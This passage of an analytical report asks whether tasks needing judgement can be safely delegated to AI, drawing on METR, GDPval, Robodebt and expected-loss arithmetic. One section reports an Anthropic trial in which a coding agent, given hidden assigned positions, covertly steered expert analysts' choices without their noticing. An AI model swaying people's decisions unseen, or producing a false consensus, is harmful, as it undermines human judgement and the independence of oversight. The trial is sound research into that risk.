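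Many of these formulas were very simple. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that adding up a few relevant facts with equal weights often forecasts better than an expert. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas a vivid detail can sway an expert in one file and be overlooked in the next.

Arithmetic matched the experts in parole and psychiatric prognosis, which most people in 1954 would have put near the top of any scale of judgement. This is strong evidence against the everyday rule, in which "judgement" includes any skill that experts cannot explain. It is weaker evidence against premise 2 under the narrower definition of judgement demand, because every study needed an outcome that researchers could look up, so the experts were estimating facts. A formula for parole violations does not specify how much risk a parole board should accept, and no study used one to decide that. The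 studies compared a formula with an expert on the same task, which is the choice an office faces, but they did not test whether the formula's errors became more common as tasks demanded more judgement.

Meehl also described a case where the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does most weeks, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. In Task B, a fixed rule might refuse a claimant with three earlier missed deadlines even though this letter went to a building that had burned down. Such exceptions call for a way to defer individual cases, but we can learn little from them about the task as a whole. People also tend to find exceptions too often, so an office that lets officers overrule a formula freely can lose the accuracy it gained by using one.

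### When expert intuition is reliable

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying experts' errors, while Gary Klein had studied the successes of fire commanders and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to explain why their conclusions differed so much, and agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and experienced firefighters meet both conditions. People who pick individual shares or forecast politics years ahead do not, though they may feel just as confident.

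Officers who decide late claims get poor feedback. If they refuse a claimant who really was in hospital, they may hear about it on appeal, but if they accept a false excuse, they will probably never find out. An officer can therefore become faster and more confident over twenty years without getting better at telling which claimants are honest.

These conditions also help to explain where AI performs well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and is rewarded for success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers. Developers find it harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Verifiability therefore affects the error rate p in the expected-loss formula as well as the share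 of errors that someone catches. It is a serious alternative to judgement demand as a predictor of AI failure, since a task with no agreed right answer gives both people and machines little to learn from.

### Messiness as a predictor of failure

METR has come closest to testing whether a score based on a task's features helps predict AI failure once the task's length is known. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers rated software and research tasks on 16 features that they expected to make real work harder for AI agents than test questions. These features include a novel situation, a limited resource and the need to coordinate in real time. The researchers counted how many features each task had and called the total its messiness.

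On one large group of these tasks, agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. The average task scored 3.2 for messiness and none scored above 8, so by this estimate a task scoring 8 would have a success rate nearly 40 percentage points below that of an average task of the same length. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not.

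This supports the general idea behind premise 3, because a rater who reads a task can learn something about AI failure that they couldn't learn from its length alone. It doesn't establish whether judgement is what matters. Among the 16 features, the lack of an explicit scoring standard resembles judgement demand, but others cover irreversible mistakes, or the lack of any way to check one's work, which is a matter of verifiability. The total counts all the features equally, so we can't tell which ones cause the agents trouble. METR's researchers also chose features they already expected to affect AI performance, so finding no relationship would have been surprising.

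Between January 2023 and May 2025, AI success rates on tasks that take a person less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both the messier and the cleaner half. A score of this kind might help an office rank tasks for a given AI system, but it would not identify tasks that AI will never do well.

The narrow range of tasks may have hidden a stronger relationship. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success. Studies graded by computer must leave out most tasks like Task C, and a study with few high-judgement tasks cannot show much about their effect. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selection makes AI look far more capable than it is in ordinary work. He used internal figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task at which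 agents succeed 80% of the time. Faisal (2026) reports Naam's estimates in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tests were 33 and 41 times longer.

A gap that large suggests that something other than length matters a great deal in real work. But the tasks staff give an agent differ from test questions in many ways. They may depend on a company's own software or need access the agent lacks, and some may be impossible for anyone.

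### METR's tests of open-ended work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that METR added in November 2026 because they require judgement. In one task, AI models had to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, according to Faisal, recent models could finish checkable tasks that take a person about a working week.

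This contrast is the best recent evidence for premise 2. METR decided which tasks needed judgement based on what the tasks involved, and the models did much worse on them. However, there were only a few such tasks, and METR mostly estimated how long people would need for them, so they are hard to compare with other tasks of the same length. The models were also improving. A year earlier, METR's graders had rated every design "clearly below the bar", but one recent model reached "borderline above the bar", though METR still would not have used its work.

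The results do not support premise 3, because the tasks that needed judgement were also hard to verify. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that both kinds of task are difficult to study, and he treated them as one group. To separate them, METR would need some tasks with open goals whose results are easy to check, such as planning a week of meals within a budget, where the choice of dishes is open but anyone can add up the cost. It would also need tasks with one right answer that is difficult to confirm, such as estimating how many claimants lied about their reasons.

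### The same work under different graders

An AI agent's success rate can depend heavily on how its work is graded. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR researchers gave an agent 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of the tasks. When the researchers reviewed the code as a project's maintainers would, they found none of it ready to use. Even the code that passed the tests needed about 26 minutes of further work on average, because of problems such as missing documentation, too few new tests or poor style.

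Most of these faults broke conventions that the maintainers could have written down, so they don't show that AI can satisfy tests but lacks judgement. The automatic tests covered only part of what the maintainers wanted, and the agent did better on that part than on the rest. An office could see the same pattern with Task A if it checked every payment but never read the letters explaining the payments to claimants.

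In autumn 2025, expert graders for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, judged the best model's work to be as good as a professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. GDPval's tasks include plans, reports and recommendations, many of which would get middling or high scores on the federal guidelines factor, so AI can do well on tasks with high judgement scores.

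GDPval also reports a small experiment that kept the work the same but shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data and what format the client wanted. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts. This is close to what premise 2 predicts for rule gaps, and it is better evidence than a comparison between different tasks because the length and subject of the work hardly changed. But the model may have failed because it could not guess what the client wanted. If so, the experiment tested its response to missing information that a single question to the client could have supplied.

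Another test from the same season produced a far lower figure. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, architecture, data analysis and product design. Graders asked whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on only six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Agents have improved a great deal since, so this figure is out of date, but it is still useful to compare with GDPval's 47.6% because both tests used the same generation of AI systems.

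The amount of judgement required does not explain the gap very well. The projects had taken freelancers about 29 hours on average, compared with about seven for a GDPval task, and they used many kinds of file that agents handled badly. Common faults included missing parts, damaged files and poor-quality work. The few projects on which agents succeeded were mostly creative, such as making images or editing audio, along with some writing and data collection. A judgement score would have ranked a logo as riskier to delegate than an architectural drawing, because a client leaves almost everything about a logo to the designer, whereas the drawing has to match a set of measurements. Six successes are too few to support a general rule, but they are evidence against the rule that AI fails more often on tasks that require more judgement.

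### Two kinds of work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for different tasks inside one company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October 2026, agents at the company succeeded without human intervention at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. The estimate was 25% for tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, or running a finished model for users.

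The two kinds of work differ by 54 percentage points, which is more than length alone would have predicted. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, a drop of 11 points for a doubling in length.

A judgement score might not have ranked them correctly. The table shows how a rater might reasonably have scored them in advance.

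| Property | Monitoring training runs | Writing serving code | Task expected to cause more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines factor, if alarm limits are written down | 3-1 | 3-2 | Serving code |
| Guidelines factor, if the monitor decides what counts as a problem | 3-3 | 3-2 | Monitoring |
| Verifiability | Low for problems that nobody noticed | High, through tests and measurements of speed | Monitoring |
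| Tacit skill | Some | A great deal | Serving code |

Monitoring requires little judgement if the research team has listed which readings should trigger an alarm, and the score then ranks the two kinds of task correctly by success rate. If the monitor has to decide whether an odd pattern justifies stopping an expensive run, monitoring requires more judgement and the score ranks them wrongly. Someone who already knew the success rates could choose whichever description supported their view of judgement scores. A fair test needs scores fixed before the success rates are known, and even then two kinds of task would be a very small sample.

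At least on this reading, verifiability gives the wrong order too, while tacit skill gives the right one. The monitoring figure may also overstate how well agents monitor. If most runs go well, an agent that reports no problems will usually be right, even if it would miss the rare problem that matters.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents the 25% as a failure rate of 75%, but the remainder may include tasks that agents finished with some help from a person. According to The Rundown AI, people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours in an earlier OpenAI report. The charts in that report also left out uncertain outcomes. Outcomes are most likely to be uncertain where people cannot easily agree on what success means, so the charts could be missing many of the tasks most needed to test premise 2.

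OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and the company warns that their choices may have changed over time. If they do the tasks they expect an agent to get wrong themselves, high-judgement tasks will look safer in the records than they are. An office would make the same mistake if it judged AI by the claims its officers had chosen to hand over.

### Planning and execution in coding sessions

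Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and recorded whether the person or Claude made each one. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

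Deciding what counts as finished is close to what this report calls judgement demand, so these users seem to follow something like the everyday rule. Their choices don't show that Claude does this work badly, since people may do the planning simply because they know what they want and the agent lacks that information. To test premise 2, researchers would have to compare the success of similar projects planned by the person with those planned by Claude.

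The study is more informative about users. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who knew exactly what a script had to check could count as an expert without knowing how to program. Sessions with novices reached "verified success", which required hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These rates compare people doing the same kind of work, of similar estimated value, in the same month. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rate of verified success was 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

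Having a programming job mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The error rate therefore depends partly on how well the person delegating understands the problem, which a score based only on the task can't measure. A manager who has never decided a late claim might get poor results from the same AI system that works well for an experienced officer.

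Some of the gap between novices and experts may come from how Anthropic measured it. Anthropic rated expertise partly by what the user asked Claude to verify, and success partly by whether tests had passed. Asking Claude to run the tests can therefore raise both ratings, even if the code is no better. The gap is smaller but still present on the looser measure of at least partial success, which novices reached 77% of the time and more experienced users 91–92%. Anthropic could not observe whether anyone later used the work.

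### When "error" depends on the grader

In all these studies, someone has to decide which AI results were wrong. On tasks where competent people can legitimately disagree, that decision depends partly on who makes it, which can create an apparent link between judgement scores and AI failure where none exists.

In the earlier exercise, the five officers split four to one on six of the 40 late claims and three to two on four. Suppose an AI system sides with the majority every time, and one of the five officers, chosen at random, grades each decision. The grader will agree with the system on every unanimous file. The chance that the grader is an officer who disagreed with the majority is 20% on a four-to-one file and 40% on a three-to-two file. The system's measured error rate on the ten split files is therefore (6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.4) / 10, or 28%.

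The AI system looks unreliable in these figures only because nobody graded the officers' decisions. A researcher might report from the figures that the AI never fails on routine files and fails on more than a quarter of those that need judgement. But if another of the five officers graded each officer's decisions on the same ten files, the officers' average error rate would be (6 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6) / 10, or 48%.

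The problem is worst when the judgement score is based on disagreement between experts. The score then measures how often experts differ from one another, while the error rate measures how often one of them differs from the AI. The two will rise together even if the AI is as good as any of the experts. Jacobs and Wallach require that the outcome not already be part of the score, which rules out this kind of test.

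### Ways to grade underdetermined work

The simplest remedy is to have a panel grade each decision and use the majority verdict. This removes the effect of one eccentric grader and, in the example, would reduce the AI system's error rate to zero. But a different panel might reach a different verdict. If 60% of all officers would accept a particular claim, a random panel of five will still refuse it about 32% of the time. If 80% would accept it, the panel will refuse it about 6% of the time. Larger panels give more consistent verdicts, but they turn a real division of opinion into a single "correct" answer, so an AI system whose decision matches a reasonable minority's is counted as wrong.

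Graders can instead accept a range of answers. For each late claim, they would ask whether a careful officer could have reached the decision under the rule, which is roughly how a German court reviews discretion. A refusal that ignored the hospital letter would count as an error, but one that gave the letter less weight than the grader would have might not.

This is fairer to the AI, but it biases the test in the opposite direction. The more a task leaves open, the more answers are acceptable and the harder it is to make a mistake. The sergeant who may take any five men on patrol can hardly choose wrongly. Given the same work, a strict grader will therefore tend to find that AI fails more on high-judgement tasks, while a tolerant grader may find that it fails less.

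Tolerant grading can also miss a harmful pattern. Suppose an AI system refuses every claimant whose file could reasonably go either way. Each refusal falls within the acceptable range, so none counts as an error, but the system is much harsher than the officers, who would have accepted about half of those claimants. To notice this, the office has to compare the system's overall refusal rate with its officers' rate, as well as grading single decisions.

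Later outcomes seem to avoid these problems because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the decision. Meehl's comparisons used them, as did *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Judges there had to predict whether defendants would miss their court dates if released. The study estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing any more people.

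The researchers' main difficulty was that a decision often determines which outcomes can be observed. Nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. They dealt with this partly by comparing strict and lenient judges who had received similar cases, but a small benefits office is unlikely to have enough cases to do the same. It will learn how the appeals it agreed to hear turned out, but almost nothing about the ones it refused.

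Outcomes also settle only questions of fact. If the office extends the pilot and missed deadlines fall by a tenth, the AI's forecast may prove accurate. But whether the improvement was worth the money depends on how much the office values it, and deciding that was the part of the task that required judgement.

Researchers can still learn something by grading the same results twice, first counting only clear errors, such as overlooked evidence or decisions outside the rule, and then counting every departure from the majority of a panel. If officers did the same tasks and were graded the same way, and AI fell further behind them on tasks with high judgement scores by both counts, the graders' preferences would be an unlikely explanation. If it did so only by the second count, the test would mainly have measured how often AI disagrees with those particular graders.

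## Which AI errors do most harm and escape notice

AI's error rate is only one term in the expected-loss formula. Even if AI errs more often on tasks that require judgement, an office could lose more on a routine task that it handles thousands of times a year and rarely checks. Premise 2 also covers errors that do more harm or are harder to catch, but only on the assumption that these too are concentrated in high-scoring tasks.

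### A worked comparison of losses

Suppose the benefits office gives both Task A (computing payments) and Task B (deciding good cause) to an AI system for a year. The numbers below are invented.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases (N) | 10,000 | 500 |
| Error rate (p) | 1% | 10% |
| Errors | 100 | 50 |
| Share caught in time (d) | 10% | 60% |
| Uncaught errors | 90 | 20 |
| Average harm from each (c) | €500 | €1,000 |
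| Expected loss (L) | €45,000 | €20,000 |

The office loses more than twice as much on Task A as on Task B, even though the system errs ten times as often on Task B and each uncaught error there does twice as much harm. If nobody caught any errors and the average harm stayed the same, the office would lose €50,000 on each task, so the whole gap comes from the share of errors that people catch.

These detection rates may seem the wrong way round, since payments are easier to check than late claims. But offices often don't check work they consider routine, however easy it would be. A claimant who gets €40 a month too little may never learn the correct sum. A claimant whose excuse the office refuses finds out at once and can appeal. (Nobody appeals when the system wrongly accepts an excuse, so 60% would be too high for those errors.)

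The order reverses for a single case, where the expected loss is €4.50 for each payment and €40 for each late claim. A judgement score that correctly ranks the two tasks by the risk to one claimant could therefore rank them wrongly by total loss.

The next table shows how far any one number would have to move, with the others unchanged, before Task B became the costlier task.

| Number | Change in Task A | Change in Task B |
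|---|---|---|
| Cases | Below about 4,440 | Above 1,125 |
| Error rate | Below about 0.44% | Above 22.5% |
| Share caught | Above 60% | Below 10% |
| Harm per uncaught error | Below about €222 | Above €2,250 |

Some of these changes are easy to make, such as having a second program recalculate every payment. If it caught 95% of the errors, the loss on Task A would fall to €2,500. That would save €42,500, which is more than the office could save by returning every late claim to officers, even if those officers never made a mistake. But the second program doesn't help if it has the same fault as the first.

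A large loss is also not enough reason to take a task back from AI. If officers got 2% of the payments wrong and caught errors at the same rate, the loss would be €90,000, twice the loss with the AI system.

Having people check everything takes a lot of time, even at experienced companies. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that reading all the output of their AI agents would take even the company's non-technical staff half their working week. In the benefits office, if checking a payment takes three minutes and rereading a late claim takes 40, a full check would take 500 hours for Task A and about 333 for Task B. An officer could check a random 300 payments in 15 hours and would find about three errors. That might reveal a problem but would leave about 97 errors in place.

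The formula gives an average, which doesn't show whether errors come singly or all at once. With independent errors at a rate of 1%, the office would usually see between 80 and 120 wrong payments a year. If there were instead a 1% chance each year that a faulty rule corrupted every payment, the average would still be 100 errors a year, but a year with the faulty rule would have 10,000 errors and a loss of €4.5 million. Officers who calculate separately are unlikely to make the same mistake 10,000 times, unless they all follow the same faulty instructions.

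### Robodebt and the averaging of income

Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in 2015, and the government expanded it in later budgets. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Department of Human Services designed it to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to 2010–11. Robodebt matched records and calculated debts using fixed rules, so it provides no evidence about how often AI makes mistakes. It does show how a calculation that looks routine can harm a great many people.

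The Robodebt scheme had a person's income for a whole year, but benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight, so it spread the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights. It then compared this average with the income people had reported while receiving payments and based their "debts" on the difference, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains.

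A hypothetical student works full-time for 13 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each, then returns to university and claims a benefit for the other 13. She earns nothing while studying and reports this correctly. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$200, the average implies that she was overpaid A$400 each fortnight, for a total debt of A$5,200, when she owes nothing. The same calculation would have been correct for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight.

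A rater who read only the instructions for this calculation would probably give it the lowest level on the federal guidelines factor, since every step is arithmetic. The decision that required judgement was to treat a yearly total as good evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. An officer with the student's payslips would have seen the problem immediately.

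Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of at most about A$4,300 each. The royal commission, led by Catherine Holmes, concluded in 2023 that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes its finding that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and made many people feel like criminals. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt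 scheme*.

People soon noticed these errors. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In 2017, Whiteford warned about averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the scheme continued despite several official inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected the method.

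The expected-loss formula assumes that catching an error prevents the harm. In Robodebt, a claimant who won at a tribunal could escape her own debt, but the rule kept producing debts for other people. Appeals raise d only for the people who appeal, so lowering p for the rest requires changing the rule.

Defenders of judgement scores could fairly reply that a competent rater would have noticed the assumption about stable earnings and given the calculation a higher score. That depends on raters finding decisions that the task description leaves out, and the study of surgeons showed how often experts omit decisions when they explain their work. Even a higher score might not have helped. If officers had kept doing the calculation but been told to average people's income, they would have produced the same debts more slowly. The department needed to treat the choice of method as a separate task,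 and to have somebody check the method against the law before applying it to anyone.

### Judgement inside routine instructions

Programmers often leave small choices to AI agents without noticing. Schipper (2026), in *Nobody asked for it*, gave 23 models the same three programming tasks. In 69 of 83 runs that involved building an interface for exchanging data, the agents added unrequested fields to record when each entry was created. Two of the newest GPT models, however, kept to the data structure in the prompt.

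An extra field that an agent adds to a program is usually harmless, but someone may later misread it. Suppose a benefits office asks an agent for a simple program to log late claims, and the agent adds a field for the date a clerk typed in each claim. A year later, a colleague might take that date for the date the claim arrived. Some claims that arrived on time would then look late, although the program contained no mistake and nobody had decided to measure lateness by the date of entry.

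An instruction can also be routine until something unexpected happens. Suppose the office tells an agent to submit a form on another agency's website. This takes almost no judgement unless the site blocks the submission, in which case the agent has to decide whether to stop, ask or try another way, because the instruction doesn't say which to do.

A score for the whole task would not reveal this, because nearly all the cases are straightforward. The office could learn more by testing a procedure on unusual cases before using it. For an income calculation, these might include a student, a seasonal worker and someone who changed jobs mid-year. Any of these could have exposed the fault in Robodebt.

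### The Anthropic trial of judgement calls

The everyday rule would leave work like Task C to people, and premise 4 assumes that they exercise the judgement it requires. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tests a similar assumption, that the expert still makes the important decisions when an agent writes the code and offers advice.

In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report the trial in full. They asked 50 people with experience of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data about a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative offered its members an advisory service, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. A Chinese article on the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), reports that about 40% of members had enrolled and that the board wanted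 productivity to rise by about 3–4% but had not specified how to measure it.

Each analyst worked with Claude Code for about an hour. Four decisions in the analysis had two defensible options each. Any one of these choices could change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to move it to the other side of the board's threshold.

For each analyst, separate coin flips determined which option the agent would favour in each of four decisions, and a fifth determined which final recommendation it would favour. A hidden instruction gave the agent these positions and told it to make the best honest case for them, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had been assigned positions.

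| Decision | One option | The other option | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting of farms | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Direct comparison, adjusted for differences between farms | 82% |
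| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All members | 81% |

The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had had no influence. About 86% of them chose an option when the agent favoured it, and about 14% chose the same option when the agent opposed it, a difference of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If the agent's arguments never pushed anyone towards the opposite option, about 72% of the decisions would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

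KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent stated its position before the analyst did on 77% of decisions. On 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option.

Forming an opinion first only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. In 38 instances, the analyst had expressed a preference before the agent said anything. When the agent disagreed with that preference, analysts changed their minds 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then accepted the agent's recommendation when it argued for different choices.

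Afterwards, the analysts explained their decisions without access to the conversation. Most remembered their choices accurately, but 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident in their recommendation as those who had not (71 against 73 out of 100), so a manager could not have identified them by asking how confident they were.

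### How the four choices affected the recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. The estimated effect was 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

But the leans on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%, which came from a preregistered analysis. Still, the result makes sense, because an analyst whose estimate was already above or below the board's threshold had little left to decide.

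The same thing could happen in Task C. An agent might persuade the analyst to count missed deadlines instead of claimants who lost money, and then offer no view on the pilot. The analyst would write the recommendation herself, but the choice of measure might already have determined it.

KIberblick lists several limits that the researchers acknowledge. They told the agent to take a side and used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had worked as analysts for two years or less. The researchers also registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Analysts who know a client well and expect to defend their choices in front of its board might resist more.

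Another 11 people chose to do the analysis without AI. Reviewers found serious flaws in the methods or code of six of them, compared with three of the 50 who worked with the agent. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. However, participants chose their own group, so those who declined the agent may already have been weaker at coding. If the agent did cause the improvement, an office that banned it to protect its analysts' independence would see serious mistakes more often.

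### Keeping a decision with a person

The analysts did not necessarily decide wrongly. Research on overreliance usually looks at people who accept bad advice, but here both options were defensible, and an analyst who knows nothing about farming may have good reason to accept a sensible argument. The expected-loss formula would record no errors from these choices. Yet with the same data, a coin flip would have changed the recommendation the board received, and the board would have believed that either one reflected an expert's judgement.

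The trial is therefore strong evidence against premise 4 for work like Task C. It is weaker evidence about Task B, where an officer knows the regulation and has decided hundreds of similar files. But her expertise may not protect her much. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), none of research experience, education or self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence in the trial. The trial had only 50 participants, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit from any of the three.

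People who have not used AI show a similar pattern. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience, but the listed price influenced their valuations as much as it influenced students'. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and attributed their valuations to the property's features and their own professional judgement.

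This makes it hard for an office to tell whether its staff are exercising judgement. Organisations take a signature on a recommendation as proof of independent judgement, but KIberblick reports the researchers' warning that signatures are becoming less reliable proof. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, similarly concludes that when people are asked how much they relied on AI, their answers may leave out most of its influence. Written reasons have the same weakness. One argument for keeping discretion with officers was that a court can question them about a file, but an officer might sincerely give the court the AI system's reasons as her own.

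The trial also complicates Anthropic's earlier finding that people make most of the planning decisions when they work with a coding agent. The analysts had the final say on every choice, so a count of who decided could attribute every choice to them, even though the agent's leaning had determined most of them.

By the earlier definitions, the 50 analysts were getting assistance, because they kept responsibility for the task, but they had in effect delegated the judgement on most of the underdetermined decisions. An office that scores Task C highly and keeps it with an analyst should therefore find out how decisions are made between receiving the data and signing off. It could have the analyst write down which measure she would use, and why, before she opens the agent. That would not be enough by itself, because analysts who had stated a preference often gave it up.

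### One model's preferences across many users

In ordinary use, nobody randomly assigns an agent's leans. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned leans, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Random choice would have produced any particular combination in only one run out of 32, or about 3%. Preferences also vary between models. Schipper found that each line of models had a recognisable set of preferred tools, and the measure of trading volume that Gao and Xiao's agents chose depended heavily on which company's models they used.

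Suppose 20 branches each evaluate a pilot programme and must choose between the same two defensible measures. If their analysts decide independently, with no overall preference, about ten will choose each measure, and head office will see from the reports that the conclusion depends on the measure. If all 20 branches instead use an AI agent that picks one of the measures 86% of the time, about 17 will report results on that measure. Head office may mistake this for agreement among independent experts.

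The trial's figures give an idea of how little that agreement would be worth. Write each analyst's choice as +1 for one measure and −1 for the other, and suppose that the shared preference is equally likely to be either. An analyst who follows it 86% of the time and departs from it 14% of the time has a correlation with it of 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. If the analysts have no other influence in common, the correlation between any two of them is r = 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.52. The number of independent opinions that would be as informative as n correlated ones is

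n* = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 analysts, n* is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.52), or about 1.8. Adding more branches hardly helps, because n* cannot exceed 1/r, or about 1.9. Head office would therefore learn less about what analysts independently think from the 20 reports than from two analysts who had worked without the agent.

This calculation treats the agent's preference as no better than a coin flip. If the model's choice is usually well founded, agreement may be a good thing, and claimants in different branches would benefit from consistent decisions. But the agreement would still not be evidence that the choice was right, since most of it would come from a single model. According to IT之家, the researchers are concerned that many teams using the same model could produce a false consensus, which could also weaken the independence of safety reviews of AI itself.

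Correlated choices also make harmful errors harder to find. Offices often check an unusual result by asking a second person to repeat the analysis. If both people use the same model, they may make the same questionable assumption, and the second analysis will appear to confirm the first. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes will not catch the problem either, because each choice is defensible.

An agent's preferences are easier to study than a person's. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) treats an agent as a process that takes a prompt and dataset and selects an analysis partly at random. Researchers can rerun that process with the same model and tools, which they cannot do with a human researcher. Before the analyst starts, the benefits office could run its agent 20 times on the pilot data, record which measures it chooses most often, and have her give reasons for and against them.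 But reruns capture only the agent's choices. If the analyst sees a disappointing result and rewrites the prompt, rerunning the agent will not show what she would have done with a different result.

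## Turning a score into a delegation rule

Suppose the benefits office has given late claims a middling judgement score. It could delegate every task below some cut-off and keep the rest, but there are many arrangements between full delegation and none. The AI system might only gather the documents, or recommend a result, or act unless an officer objects.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have ranked such arrangements since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles. Later researchers usually define the levels roughly as follows.

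| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
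| 10 | Decides and acts without the person |

Levels 2 to 4 are assistance, and levels 7 to 10 are delegation. Levels 5 and 6 can be either, depending on what the person does. An officer who approves recommendations without reading them, or lets the time for objecting run out, has in effect delegated the decision.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that a system can have different levels of automation for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In Task B, software might collect a claimant's letters by itself (a high level), draw up a timeline for the officer to correct (a middling level), leave the choice to her, and then send the decision letter automatically.

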